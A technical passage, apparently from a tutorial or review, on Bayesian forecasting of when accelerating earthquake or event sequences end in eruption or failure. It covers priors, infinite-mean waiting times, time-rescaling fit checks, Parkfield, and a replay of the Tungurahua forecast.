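The most useful prior on t_f describes how long such accelerations usually last. If earlier ones at the same volcano lasted between a week and three months, a lognormal distribution covering that range is easy to defend and needs no cutoff. The forecaster should set the prior once, at the start of the record, because reapplying a prior of "about a month left" every morning will keep the predicted end about a month away.

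For p, Ignatieva and colleagues used a lognormal prior with a median of 1.1 and 95% of its probability between about 0.7 and 1.8, based on published values from 0.5 to 1.9. Those values come mainly from studies of aftershocks, whose rate decays along a similar curve, but it isn't obvious that the exponent of a decay after an earthquake should apply to a rise before an eruption. Ignatieva and colleagues note that nobody has yet established how the exponent varies across many eruptions.

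They also tested how much this prior mattered by replacing it with a flat one between 0.5 and 2. With the flat prior, the mean forecast date was about 2.4 hours later until around three hours before the explosion, when the two forecasts converged. The 95% intervals kept about the same width throughout. A later forecast makes sense because the flat prior gives more weight to high values of p, and at a given growth rate p/r, a higher p means more time left.

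A shift of 2.4 hours is small a day ahead but matters when only six hours remain. It also occurred even though 190 earthquakes had been recorded by 15 hours before the explosion. With ten events, the effect of the prior could easily be larger, and the only way to find out is to run the forecast under two or three reasonable priors and publish the spread.

### When the mean waiting time is infinite

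With the prior proportional to 1/t_f², the failure date has a usable median but an infinite mean. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their random-date model, in which each event raises the logarithm of the rate by ℓ.

For small ℓ, the expected time to the end is about 1/(λ₀ℓ), where λ₀ is the current rate. The wait exceeds a long time t roughly when ℓ is below 1/(λ₀t). If the forecaster's distribution for ℓ has a positive density π(0) at zero, the probability of this is

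P(wait > t) ≈ π(0)/(λ₀t)

The mean wait is infinite, because it equals the area under this probability from zero to infinity, and the area under 1/t is infinite. This holds even if ℓ is certain to be positive, which guarantees that the end will come. The cause is uncertainty about the strength of the feedback, since with ℓ known the chance of a long wait falls exponentially.

Suppose λ₀ is 0.2 events per hour and ℓ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1. Ignoring the scatter in the waits between events, the median time until the sequence ends is 100 hours, and the chance that it takes longer than t hours is 50/t. That leaves a 5% chance of more than 1,000 hours and a 0.5% chance of more than 10,000. A forecaster who simulates this and averages the results will get a meaningless number, because the average tends to rise by about 115 hours every time the number of simulations grows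 tenfold.

In an example from Li and colleagues, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. These three numbers describe the forecast well, which a mean could not do.

A forecast should therefore give the median, a few quantiles and the probability of failure within a stated period. For the last row of the earlier table, with no latest date, the probability of failure is about 32% by day 100, 52% by day 120 and 78% by day 200. The 95th percentile is around day 670. This range is much wider than the one obtained when k was known, but it accurately reflects the uncertainty with eight events and k unknown.

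People who have to act on a forecast usually need the early end of the range. Li and colleagues calculate when to start a response that takes twelve months and must be ready in time with 95% probability. The response has to start while the expected wait for the next event is at least 5.6 months, when the expected time to the end of the sequence is almost two years.

### Nine days without an event

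Suppose again that k = 5 and p = 1, and that nothing happens between day 81 and day 90. The forecaster then knows that failure did not occur by day 90, and that the events an imminent failure should have produced did not occur either.

For a trial date t_f, the expected number of events in those nine days is 5 ln[(t_f − 81)/(t_f − 90)]. Each date's updated likelihood is its likelihood from day 81 times the probability that a gap lasts at least that long in rescaled time. The last two columns show weights relative to the highest in each column.

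| Failure date | Expected events, days 81 to 90 | Chance of none, Poisson | Chance of none, gamma (α = 4) | Weight, Poisson | Weight, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 100 | 3.2 | 4% | 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Day 110 | 1.9 | 16% | 6% | 0.91 | 1 |
| Day 120 | 1.3 | 27% | 23% | 1 | 0.85 |
| Day 140 | 0.8 | 44% | 58% | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Since day 81, the most likely date has moved from about day 99 to day 117 under the Poisson model, and from about day 101 to day 114 under the gamma model. Day 100 is now doubtful under the Poisson model and unlikely under the gamma model.

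A silence can be weaker evidence under the gamma model than under the Poisson model. If failure is due on day 140, a nine-day silence is shorter than one average gap. The probability of an event within nine days is then 42% under the gamma model and 56% under the Poisson model, so the silence is less surprising under the gamma model. Day 140 is still unlikely under the gamma model because the earlier gaps were too short for a failure that late.

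On the morning of day 90, a program that refits only when a new event arrives would still forecast failure near day 100, so it should also refit on a schedule. Silence counts as evidence only if the instruments were working, so the calculation has to leave out any hours when the network was down. If k is also unknown, a quiet spell lowers the estimate of k as well as moving the date. The model does not allow for the acceleration stopping, so a long silence keeps moving the forecast date later.

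### Computing the posterior

With two or three unknowns, a grid is the simplest method and the easiest to check. For the Poisson model, the integral over k has a closed form for any p. Replace L by

G = [t_f^(1−p) − (t_f − τ)^(1−p)]/(1 − p)

and raise each (t_f − t_i) to the power p. That leaves only p and t_f.

1. Choose perhaps 50 values of p and 200 of the remaining time, spacing the times evenly on a logarithmic scale.
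2. At each of the 10,000 combinations, add the logarithm of the prior to the logarithm of the likelihood.
3. Subtract the largest result from all of them before taking exponentials, so that the computer doesn't round everything to zero.
4. Multiply each by the area of its grid cell and divide by the total.
5. Add up the cells for each date to get the posterior for t_f.

The next step is to double the number of grid points and, separately, the latest date. If the first change moves the quantiles, the grid is too coarse, and if the second does, the bound is influencing the forecast. At the instant an event arrives, the likelihood has an infinitely tall but extremely narrow spike at a failure time equal to that instant. In the eight-gap example the spike holds less than 0.1% of the probability, but a grid point too close to it can get far more. The spike vanishes as soon as some time passes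 without an event.

A grid becomes impractical with five or six unknowns. Markov chain Monte Carlo can then be used to draw samples from the posterior. Its basic form, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, proposes a small random change to the current values and accepts it if the posterior density is higher there. If the density is only a third as high, the algorithm accepts the change with probability one third, and otherwise keeps the current values and counts them again. After enough steps, the share of samples in any range of values is close to that range's posterior probability.

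Sampling is slow because k, p and t_f are correlated. Their probable values lie along a narrow curved ridge, and most steps leave it. It usually helps to sample the current rate, the logarithm of the remaining time and p instead, because the data determine the current rate fairly well without the other two. Ignatieva and colleagues used a more efficient sampler, which uses the slope of the posterior to choose its steps. They ran 20,000 iterations, discarded the first 1,000, and repeated the run from ten random starting points to compare the results.

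The Gelman–Rubin statistic, the usual check, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be very close to 1. A good value shows that the chains agree, but they may all miss a long tail or stop at the same artificial bound. A useful further test is to simulate sequences with failure dates drawn from the prior, fit them, and count how often the 95% intervals contain the true date. A program that fails this test can't be trusted with data from a real volcano.

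### Parkfield

The best-known forecast from a handful of events concerns moderate earthquakes near Parkfield, California, a sequence that was not accelerating. They struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, at intervals of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, for an average of 21.8. According to the US Geological Survey, the seismologists W. H. Bakun and T. V. McEvilly proposed in 1979 that similar earthquakes break the same stretch of the San Andreas fault about every 22 years.

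In 1985 Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast another magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield within five years of 1988. According to CISN, California's earthquake monitoring network, a national council endorsed the forecast, and the USGS told the state that the earthquake had a high probability of occurring between 1985 and 1993. It did not strike until 28 September 2004, 38 years after the previous one (*The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake and the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment*).

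A window of five years either side of 1988 was narrow for that record, since two of the five earlier gaps had differed from the average by about ten years. The standard deviation of the gaps is 7.2 years. Dividing by √5 gives 3.2 years, but this measures only the uncertainty in the average, and the next gap can differ from the average by much more.

A second source of error is that a plug-in interval treats the estimated parameters as exact. A posterior predictive interval instead averages the forecast over the parameter values that the data allow. For lognormal gaps, the plug-in forecast for the logarithm of the next gap is a normal distribution with standard deviation s, estimated from the n observed gaps. With the usual flat priors on the mean of the logarithms and on the logarithm of their standard deviation, the predictive forecast is a Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of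 freedom and scale s√(1 + 1/n), which has much longer tails when n is 5.

The next table applies both to the five gaps, with a Poisson model for comparison. The last two columns take into account the 19 quiet years up to 1985.

| Forecast | 95% range for the next gap | Chance of an earthquake from 1985 to 1993 | Chance of none before the 2004 date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, plug-in | 10 to 42 years | 61% | 7% |
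| Lognormal, posterior predictive | 7 to 62 years | 54% | 17% |
| Poisson, posterior predictive | 0.6 to 119 years | 26% | 50% |

This simplified recalculation does not use Bakun and Lindh's method, but none of its three forecasts comes near the 95% probability that some studies gave for an earthquake before 1993. USGS's *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994) described those studies as "over-simplified". Under the predictive lognormal forecast, a wait until 2004 had about a one-in-six chance.

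Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that the 2004 earthquake also differed in character from the predicted one, and that a simple null hypothesis would have led people to expect it anyway. The Poisson row gives some support to the second point. Five gaps were too few to establish that earthquakes at Parkfield recur at regular intervals.

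### Borrowing from other sequences

When a sequence has few events, earlier sequences of the same kind can help estimate its p. A hierarchical model treats each sequence's p as a draw from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the sequences. If the common distribution and the error in the new sequence's own estimate are both roughly normal, the combined estimate is an average of that estimate and the group mean, each weighted by one over its variance.

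Suppose p has averaged 1.0 in earlier eruptions, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and ten earthquakes in a new sequence give an estimate of 1.8, with a standard error of 0.6. The new estimate gets a weight of 20%, and the combined estimate is 1.16. If more earthquakes cut the standard error to 0.15 and the new estimate stays at 1.8, its weight rises to 80% and the combined estimate to 1.64. The same approach works for α, starting from a general value such as the CV of 0.5 that Ellsworth and colleagues proposed.

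Forecasters can also pool the errors of past forecasts. Chen and colleagues ran their method on 70 rock slopes that had failed and compared the predicted and actual dates. Early in the acceleration, the slopes failed on average 7.3 days after the predicted date, with a standard deviation of 9.7 days. At the last observation before failure, the average was 1.0 day and the standard deviation 1.4 days. Chen and colleagues shift each new forecast by the average error and widen it to reflect the spread, which corrects for a wrong curve as well as for noisy data. But measuring errors in days treats slopes that took a week to fail the same as slopes that took a year, so errors relative to the remaining time might carry over better to new slopes.

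Pooling sequences helps only if they are alike. Most available sequences ended in an eruption or a collapse, so a prior built from them describes how long an acceleration lasts before such an event, but not how often an acceleration stops without one.

### Averaging over distributions

A forecaster who can't decide between two gap distributions can use model averaging, which makes a forecast with each one and combines the full probability distributions of those forecasts, weighted by how well each model accounts for the data.

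In the eight-gap example on day 90, with k = 5 and equal prior odds, the data are about 17 times as probable under the gamma model as under the Poisson model, so the gamma model's weight is roughly 95%. The gamma model's 95% interval runs from about day 103 to day 137, and the Poisson model's from about day 101 to day 208. Averaging the two models moves the upper end of the gamma interval from about day 137 to about day 143. The comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for the gamma model, because the example fixes α at a value that fits these gaps well.

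Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2024), in *Earthquake forecasting from paleoseismic records*, applied model averaging to 93 fault segments, using large earthquakes dated mostly from geological evidence. Only 14 of the segments had more than ten events. For each segment, they fitted Poisson, gamma, Weibull, inverse Gaussian and lognormal models and weighted each model by e^(−d/2), where d is the model's Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (an estimate of how badly it would predict new data) minus the lowest of the five. They preferred this to weighting by posterior probability because it depends less on the priors and doesn't assume that one of the models is true.

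One model received at least 95% of the weight on 65 segments (the Weibull on 41, the lognormal on 15, the gamma on 5 and the inverse Gaussian on 4). No model dominated on the other 28. Averaging the models mostly changes the limits of a forecast's interval. For the Thousand Palms segment of the San Andreas fault, averaging raises the median probability of a large earthquake within 50 years from 39% with the best single model to 40%, but it raises the upper end of the 95% interval from 45% to 58%.

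Wang and colleagues then removed the last earthquake from each record and tried to forecast it. The averaged 95% intervals contained its date on 79 of the 93 segments, or 85%, and 13 of the 14 misses came from records with fewer than seven events left. The Poisson intervals were about twice as wide and contained the date on 89 segments. Wang and colleagues favour the averaged forecasts because their mean squared error was smaller on 77 segments. That is reasonable for many purposes, but a 95% interval that misses 15% of the time is a serious fault when the forecast informs a safety decision.

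The weights also seem to differ too much between models for such short records. When Wang and colleagues removed a single earthquake, the best model changed on 47 of the 93 segments. The stated uncertainty can also be surprisingly small. The Lake Edgar segment has five dated earthquakes, and the four gaps between them would leave even a Poisson rate uncertain by about 50%. Yet the 95% interval for its 50-year probability extends only about 20% either side of the median. This may be because the method represents dating errors by fitting 100 simulated versions of each record together. If the calculation treats these partly as separate evidence, it will overstate the amount of data and make the interval too narrow.

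Even the conclusion that most large earthquakes recur fairly regularly is open to dispute. *Occurrence of major earthquakes is as stochastic as smaller ones* examines long sediment records from Nepal, New Zealand, Indonesia, Chile and Cascadia, and finds that an exponential distribution fits the gaps between earthquakes. Wang and colleagues preferred a Weibull for the Chilean margin and for the full Cascadia segment. This dispute is a good reason to keep the Poisson model in the average, even where its weight is small.

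### Bayesian forecasts in real time

A live system has to do all of this without anyone choosing the data by hand. *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method* (Boué, Lesage and colleagues, 2015) describes one built for the volcano Colima, in Mexico. Software detects the earthquakes and sorts them by type. Because the software makes mistakes, the forecast uses a probability distribution for the event rate, based on the classifier's performance, instead of a plain count. Bayesian fitting then gives a new distribution for the eruption time at each observation time.

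Boué and colleagues judge whether a forecast is reliable by how narrow the distribution is and whether it stays in the same place as new data arrive. The second criterion matters because a narrow distribution can still be wrong, as it was at the Stampa slope.

For explosions that followed a single acceleration, the forecasts became accurate and reliable after about 80% of the sequence had passed. In a ten-day sequence, that leaves about two days of warning. Sequences with several accelerations were harder to forecast, probably because the model has only one curve.

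A follow-up, *Performance of the 'Material Failure Forecast Method' in real-time situations*, applied the approach to 64 sequences before eruptions at Colima, Piton de la Fournaise on Réunion and Merapi on Java. The real-time method forecast 36% of the eruptions, but 83% of the cases that met the reliability criteria. The criteria therefore help identify which forecasts to ignore. But because all 64 sequences ended in an eruption, the 83% does not measure the chance that an eruption will follow when a new acceleration meets the criteria.

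## Checking the fit to recorded events

A forecast can be narrow and steady even when its model describes the recorded earthquakes badly. A forecaster can at least check whether those earthquakes look like a typical sample from the fitted model.

### One yardstick for every model

Rescaled time removes the acceleration, but the gaps still follow a gamma, Weibull or other distribution. Integrating the full hazard, which depends on both λ(t) and the time since the last event, also removes the dependence on that distribution. By the time-rescaling theorem, if the model is right, the transformed gaps are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, so the same test works for every model.

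For a renewal model the calculation is short. If S(x) is the probability that a rescaled gap lasts longer than x, the transformed gap is

y = −ln S(x)

For a Poisson model, y equals x. The model's probability of a gap shorter than the observed one is u = 1 − e^(−y). If the model is right, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Probabilists proved the general theorem around 1970. Yosihiko Ogata turned it into a practical check on earthquake models in *Statistical models for earthquake occurrences and residual analysis for point processes* (1988). Brown, Barbieri and colleagues did the same for nerve impulses in *The Time-Rescaling Theorem and Its Application to Neural Spike Train Data Analysis* (2001), and gave a proof that needs only calculus and elementary probability. The probability density of a record that ends at an event is the product, over all events, of the hazard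 at that event and e^(−y), where y is the transformed gap before the event. Switching from event times to transformed gaps divides this density by the hazard at every event. This leaves the product of the e^(−y) terms, which is the density of independent exponential gaps.

For the earlier eight-gap sequence, with k = 5 and failure on day 100, the eight values of u run from 0.51 to 0.79 under the Poisson model. Eight values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would all exceed 0.5 only about once in 250 tries. Under the gamma model with α = 4, the values run from 0.32 to 0.87, which is closer to uniform but still rather bunched.

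### What each plot can reveal

The quantile plot helps find unusual gaps. It shows the n transformed gaps, sorted from shortest to longest, against their expected values. The expected value of the mth gap is about −ln(1 − b), where b = (m − ½)/n. If the model fits, the points should follow the diagonal. Missing events lift the last points above the line, and events listed twice pull the first points below it.

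The Kolmogorov–Smirnov plot, which shows the sorted values of u against b, is better for detecting an error in the overall shape of the distribution. If an analyst fits a Poisson model to regular events, short and long gaps are both rarer than the model predicts, so the points start above the diagonal and end below it. Clustered events produce the opposite pattern. For a correct model with known parameters and more than a few dozen events, all the points stay within 1.36/√n of the diagonal 95% of the time, and within 1.63/√n 99% of the time.

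Brown and colleagues add narrower bounds for each point separately, at most 0.98/√n either side. In a long record, some points will cross these bounds by chance. Brown and colleagues suggest looking for a run of neighbouring points outside the bounds, but chance departures also come in runs because neighbours in a sorted list are strongly correlated.

Neither plot uses the order of the gaps, so an analyst can check for dependence by plotting each u against the next one. The points should fill the square evenly. If events trigger other events, short gaps tend to follow short gaps and the points cluster in one corner. The autocorrelation extends this check to gaps further apart. Under the right model, it should show no significant structure at any lag, according to *A common goodness-of-fit framework for neural population models*. The usual 95% bounds are ±1.96/√n, and if an analyst examines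 100 lags, about five will cross them by chance.

A slowly varying error in the fitted rate matters more for a failure date than any of these faults, and it is easy to miss. Suppose a Poisson model implies 640 events, but the true rate is 20% above the fitted rate in the first half of rescaled time and 20% below it in the second. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov plot shifts by about 0.009, against a 95% bound of 0.054, and it would take more than 20,000 events for this plot to show the error reliably. The autocorrelation at short lags is mostly positive but only about 0.04, half its 95% bound. The event counts, however, are about 384 in the first half and 256 in the second, each more than three standard deviations from the 320 the model implies. A plot of event count against rescaled time is therefore a useful addition, and should be a straight line if the model fits.

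Ogata used data on 483 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more off north-eastern Japan, from 1885 to 1980. Most of the plots looked random after the transformation, but one showed too much variation, and Ogata traced the excess to an unusual swarm in 1938. Peng (2017), in *Deep Dive*, points out that such misfits are easy to locate because each transformed time corresponds to a known earthquake.

### Why the usual bounds are too lenient

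The standard bounds apply when the analyst knows the parameters in advance. In practice the analyst estimates them from the same events, so the plot lies closer to the diagonal than it would with the true values. Even when the only fitted parameter is a constant Poisson rate, the correct 95% bound is about 1.09/√n, a fifth narrower than the standard one.

In *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes*, Baars, Can and Laeven (2025) simulated 500 records of roughly 5,000 events each from self-exciting models. They fitted the correct model to each record and applied the usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the transformed gaps. At the 5% level, the test should have rejected about 25 of the 500 fits, but it rejected none.

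A test that almost never rejects the right model is worse at rejecting a wrong one. When the simulated events came from a Poisson process with a regular cycle, the usual test rejected the self-exciting model in 165 of 500 records, while a corrected test by Baars and colleagues rejected it in 242.

They also retested Ogata's earthquake model. The usual test gives a p-value of 0.64, which looks like a good fit, while two versions of the corrected test give 0.11 and 0.06. The fit looks worse under the corrected test, but this is weak evidence against the model because that test reduces the 483 earthquakes to six numbers.

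The corrected test does not yet cover accelerating sequences, because it assumes a process whose behaviour stays the same over time. For those, the practical choice is a parametric bootstrap, which gets the bounds from simulated records:

1. Simulate a record from the fitted model, up to the same cut-off time as the real one. Draw each rescaled gap x from the gap distribution and solve for the next event time. If p = 1, this just means multiplying the remaining time by e^(−x/k) at every event.
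2. Refit the model to the simulated record, exactly as for the real one.
3. Transform the gaps with the refitted values and note the largest distance from the diagonal.
4. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The distance that 95% of the simulated records stay within is the new bound.

Step 2 is the slow one, but without it the simulation only reproduces the lenient bounds. Kling and Vetter (2024), in *On goodness-of-fit testing for self-exciting point processes*, report that a bootstrap test works in practice for a wide range of self-exciting models. Their proof covers only Poisson processes with a changing rate, though these are the case closest to an accelerating Poisson model.

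### The Tungurahua record

The Tungurahua sequence began at 06:00 Universal Time on 13 July 2013, and the explosion came 1.241 days later. An analyst picked just over 1,000 long-period earthquakes by hand, using the seismometer closest to the summit. Bell and colleagues found that most of them had very similar waveforms, which suggests that a single source repeatedly produced them and so supports using a renewal model.

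Each earthquake shook the instrument for 20 to 30 seconds. The gaps between earthquakes had shrunk to that length by 200 minutes before the explosion, when Ignatieva and colleagues stopped fitting. Each of their four fitted curves implies about 640 earthquakes up to that point.

The Poisson model clearly failed, with many points outside even the 99% bounds and a poor fit to both the shortest and the longest gaps. This was to be expected, because the gamma model's estimate of α was 2.26 (95% interval 2.03 to 2.49). A gamma distribution with that α differs from the exponential by up to 0.16 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov plot, three times the 95% bound for 640 events. About 70 events would have been enough to show a difference of that size.

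The gamma model fitted well, apart from a slight bow in the middle of the plot that just crossed the 95% bounds, and about 5% of gaps that were longer than it predicted. The Weibull was passable, fitting most gaps about as well as the gamma but doing worse at both extremes. The inverse Gaussian fitted slightly better than the gamma, especially for long gaps, and stayed inside the bounds. For all three models, the plots of neighbouring gaps and the autocorrelations out to 100 lags showed no serious dependence between gaps.

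Ignatieva and colleagues used the standard bounds, so the gamma model's small breach of them is probably more significant than it looks, and the fact that the inverse Gaussian stays within them is less reassuring. When the two distributions have the same CV, they differ by at most about 0.06 on this plot, so 640 events are barely enough to tell them apart.

Ignatieva and colleagues also simulated ten records from the gamma model. The longest gaps in the real record were more extreme than any in the simulations when transformed by the gamma and Weibull models, but looked similar to the simulated ones when transformed by the inverse Gaussian model. Ten simulations are few, since even if the model were correct, the real record's longest gap would exceed all ten simulated ones about one time in eleven. They do not report refitting the model to each simulated record.

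Randomly removing 5% of the simulated earthquakes produced outliers like those in the real data, so missed events could explain the excess of long gaps. Another possible cause is the increase in regularity towards the end. A gamma distribution with one average α, fitted to a mixture of irregular early gaps and regular late ones, would predict too few long gaps and too few near the most common length. Ignatieva and colleagues found both faults in their histogram. Plotting each half of the record separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

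The table gives their estimates of t_f, in days from the start of the sequence, and of p.

| Model | t_f, mean | t_f, 95% interval | p, mean | p, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1.326 | 1.177 to 1.506 | 1.29 | 0.88 to 1.77 |
| Gamma | 1.321 | 1.197 to 1.464 | 1.29 | 0.95 to 1.68 |
| Weibull | 1.331 | 1.210 to 1.474 | 1.40 | 1.03 to 1.80 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 1.301 | 1.153 to 1.484 | 0.97 | 0.63 to 1.34 |
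| Actual explosion | 1.241 | | | |

All four intervals contain the true date, but all four means are later than it. The intervals for p are also wide. Even with data from hundreds of earthquakes, they are only about a fifth narrower than the prior's 95% range (about 0.7 to 1.8) under the Poisson model, and a third narrower under the others.

The inverse Gaussian model gives the mean date closest to the actual date and has the best plots, but its curve may be the least accurate of the four. Its fitted values imply about 223 earthquakes by 15 hours before the explosion, compared with about 188 for the gamma model and around 190 in the record. These rough figures suggest that the inverse Gaussian model described the scatter better but the trend worse. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov plot would barely show such an error.

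### Information criteria and the held-out future

Information criteria such as AIC and BIC can rank several models, while the plots check one at a time. With 640 events, an additional parameter has to raise ln L by more than 1 to lower the AIC and by more than about 3.2 to lower the BIC. For gaps with α = 2.26, the gamma model raises ln L over the Poisson model by about 0.15 per gap, or roughly 98 in total, so its AIC and BIC would both be much lower.

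The comparison is valid only if every model uses the same events over the same period. Each likelihood must also include the factor λ(t_i), because each model rescales time differently.

Information criteria such as AIC rank the models in a set, but they can't show whether the best of them fits well or whether a better model exists outside the set. According to Peng, this is why Ogata examined the transformed times. Brown and colleagues suggest using the criteria together with the plots.

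AIC estimates how well a model would predict a new record of the same process over the same period. Ordinary cross-validation, which removes events at random and predicts them from the rest, has a similar aim. Cross-validation is too easy a test for an accelerating sequence, because the events before and after a removed event largely determine the rate between them, and a forecaster has only the earlier events.

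Cross-validation that leaves out the future is closer to the real task of forecasting. The analyst fits each model to the events up to some time s, averages over the posterior the probability density that the model gives to the events in the next stretch, and takes the logarithm of that average. The analyst then repeats this for later values of s and adds up the results. The model with the highest total predicted best.

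El-Aroui (2025), in *On the use and misuse of time-rescaling to assess the goodness-of-fit*, applies a similar idea to the transformed gaps of self-exciting models. This predictive version of time-rescaling assesses forecasting accuracy and, at least in long records, removes the bias from plugging in estimated parameters.

If each step predicts only the next event, the log probabilities over the whole record add up to the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. BIC approximates the same quantity, so predicting one event at a time mostly repeats the BIC comparison. Predicting a longer stretch tests the curve more severely. At Tungurahua, the fitted gamma and inverse Gaussian curves both imply about 640 earthquakes before the cut-off, but for the next 100 minutes the gamma implies about 180 and the inverse Gaussian about 140. The true number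 for those 100 minutes is uncertain because the earthquake signals merge.

### From a good fit to a failure date

A model can pass these checks and still leave t_f very uncertain. At the Tungurahua cut-off, the gamma model's 95% interval for t_f ran from 2.3 to 8.7 hours ahead. Curves across that whole range fit the recorded earthquakes reasonably well, and they differ most after the cut-off, where the plots have no points.

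The plots also give every gap equal weight, although the forecast date depends mostly on the latest gaps. According to the gamma curve, 55% of the Tungurahua earthquakes before the cut-off occurred when t_f was more than twice as far away as it was at the cut-off. If k and p are known, these earthquakes supply only about a fifth of the information about t_f. A closer fit to the early and middle gaps can therefore improve a model's plots while barely improving the forecast date.

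If a model fits the last few hours badly, the pooled plots may hardly change, even though the forecast depends on those hours. A separate plot of the most recent third of the events shows the recent fit better, although its bounds are about 1.7 times as wide.

These checks do not test the assumption that the same curve continues from the last recorded event to the explosion. When Ignatieva and colleagues replayed the sequence as if it were live, the inverse Gaussian model was consistently worse at forecasting the explosion than the other three models until very close to the end, even though its plots showed the best fit.

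## Replaying forecasts as the data arrived

The Tungurahua replay was a pseudo-prospective test, and the reliability of such a test depends on how strictly the analyst excludes later information.

### Running the replay

1. Fix the forecast times by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as every half hour.
2. At each forecast time s, delete everything after s. Keep the silence between the last event and s, and allow only failure times later than s.
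3. Redo every step of the analysis that uses data, including the choice of start date and of the smallest event to count, then refit the model.
4. Save the whole posterior for t_f. A forecast with a mean six hours late may have given the true hour a fair chance or almost none, and the mean alone can't distinguish the two.
5. At the end, compare each saved posterior with the actual date.

Ignatieva and colleagues used 50 equal steps of about 36 minutes. The first steps added about three earthquakes each and the last ones about 60, so early and late forecasts changed for very different reasons. Because neighbouring forecasts also share nearly all their data, 50 forecasts of one explosion are much closer to one test than to 50 independent tests.

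### Where hindsight gets in

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025), a review, warns that modellers' knowledge of later data can indirectly influence a pseudo-prospective test. Deleting the later events does not rule out this influence.

Hindsight can enter a replayed forecast through the choice of start date. The Tungurahua record starts when the regular earthquakes began, but a forecaster at the time could not have known that a sequence had begun. Lei and colleagues have a similar problem at Axial Seamount. They rerun their forecasts from earlier dates to see how the results change as data accumulate, but they keep the start date they calculated from the latest data. Their sealed forecasts don't have this problem.

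Ending the record 200 minutes before the explosion required hindsight, as the first section explained. The 50-step replay avoided this problem by running right up to the explosion, but quoting its best forecast also relies on hindsight, because nobody could have known at the time which forecast was best.

The prior on p was less of a problem at Tungurahua, since it rested on papers from the 1990s and a forecaster could have used it in 2013. The power law itself is more suspect, because Ignatieva and colleagues deliberately chose a sequence already known to fit it.

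Analysts also cleaned the Tungurahua record after the explosion, picking the earthquakes by hand. The observatory's own catalogue held fewer than half of them. If the others were missing at random, the α of the catalogued events would drop from 2.26 to about 1.3, and with k and p known, the standard error of the forecast date would roughly double.

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) measured how much using corrected data can inflate a forecasting method's score. A system that uses AI to write forecasting software had scored 11% better than the official US ensemble on COVID-19 hospital admissions. The ensemble had made its forecasts live, from early counts, while the new system had the corrected counts. The two did equally well where later corrections changed the latest count by 1% or less, but the new system scored 31% better where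 corrections changed it by more than a quarter. Bracher and Funk conclude that this leak explains almost all of the gain. The method may still be good, since a revised version came first in live forecasting the following season.

Replaying a forecast requires the data as they stood at each moment. For a volcano, these can come from hourly archives of the live catalogue, or from rerunning the detection software on the raw recordings without later corrections.

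Hindsight is hardest to remove from the choice of sequence. Bell and colleagues describe the Tungurahua sequence as "resembling a theoretical ideal to a degree not reported before". A method that works there may do much worse on an ordinary sequence, and a replay that is known to end in an explosion can't produce a false alarm. A partial safeguard is delayed prospective testing, the review's term for keeping models isolated from any data recorded after the forecast time. If analysts freeze their program before an eruption and run it afterwards, they can't adjust the method to the outcome, but they can still choose which eruption to run it on.

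### Fifty forecasts for one explosion

For roughly the first half of the sequence, the forecasts were of little use because the intervals were very wide and the means changed erratically. About 15 hours before the explosion, after some 190 earthquakes, the mean settled at around 1.5 days from the start of the record, which was about six hours too late. It then moved towards the true time, and the gamma and Poisson forecasts were closest about 5.3 hours before the explosion.

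The forecasts worsened again from about four hours before the explosion. Half an hour before it, the mean date was back at about 1.5 days, so the forecast put the explosion nearly seven hours away. The estimate of p stayed near 1.2 until about three hours before the explosion and then climbed steadily.

The gamma and Poisson dates stayed very close throughout. The Weibull model gave similar means, but its 95% intervals were clearly wider until about eight hours before the explosion. Until very near the end, the inverse Gaussian model gave dates that were consistently too late and had wider intervals than the other models.

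The reversal is only partial, because by the 200-minute cut-off the model with the best fit also gave the most accurate date. Its lead of about half an hour is small, though, compared with intervals six to eight hours wide. The evidence against the inverse Gaussian model comes from the earlier forecasts, which are the ones that would have given people time to leave.

In their own replay with the gamma model, Bell and colleagues found a mean date that was about an hour late but within its uncertainty. It was stable until 90% of the sequence had passed, about three hours before the explosion, and then became later. Both teams included Andrew Bell and analysed the same earthquakes, so this is not independent confirmation. But the two analyses gave mean dates about an hour apart even though they used the same gap distribution, which indicates how much the details matter.

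### Why the best fit gave the worst dates

The Poisson model did well despite its poor fit because, as explained earlier, α is nearly uncorrelated with t_f.

Ignatieva and colleagues attribute the inverse Gaussian model's late forecast mainly to the earthquake record. Once the earthquakes merged, the recorded rate fell below the true rate. When they fitted the models to data up to 100 minutes before the explosion, the inverse Gaussian curve stayed close to the recorded counts until around hour 29, less than an hour before the explosion. Because those counts were too low, the curve put the failure too late. The gamma curve followed the counts less closely, which was an advantage in this case.

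This explains the errors in the last few hours but not the earlier ones. Ten hours before the explosion, the replayed data included none of the merged earthquakes, yet the dates forecast with the inverse Gaussian were already too late. Ignatieva and colleagues suggest that the shape of the distribution may make its estimates accurate only once the earthquake rate has risen a lot.

The increasing regularity of the earthquakes may be a better explanation. In both the gamma and the inverse Gaussian fits, regularity rose roughly linearly from about 13 hours before the explosion, but the models assumed it was constant. This does little harm to the gamma model, because its slope, α(1 − x), averages zero at the right rate whatever the CV. The inverse Gaussian slope contains 1/x, so it depends heavily on short gaps, which are more common when events are irregular. If the true CV of inverse Gaussian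 gaps falls from 1 to 0.6 while the model assumes 0.8 throughout, the best-fitting rate is about 13% too high early on and 11% too low later. The fitted curve then rises too slowly and tends to forecast the explosion too late.

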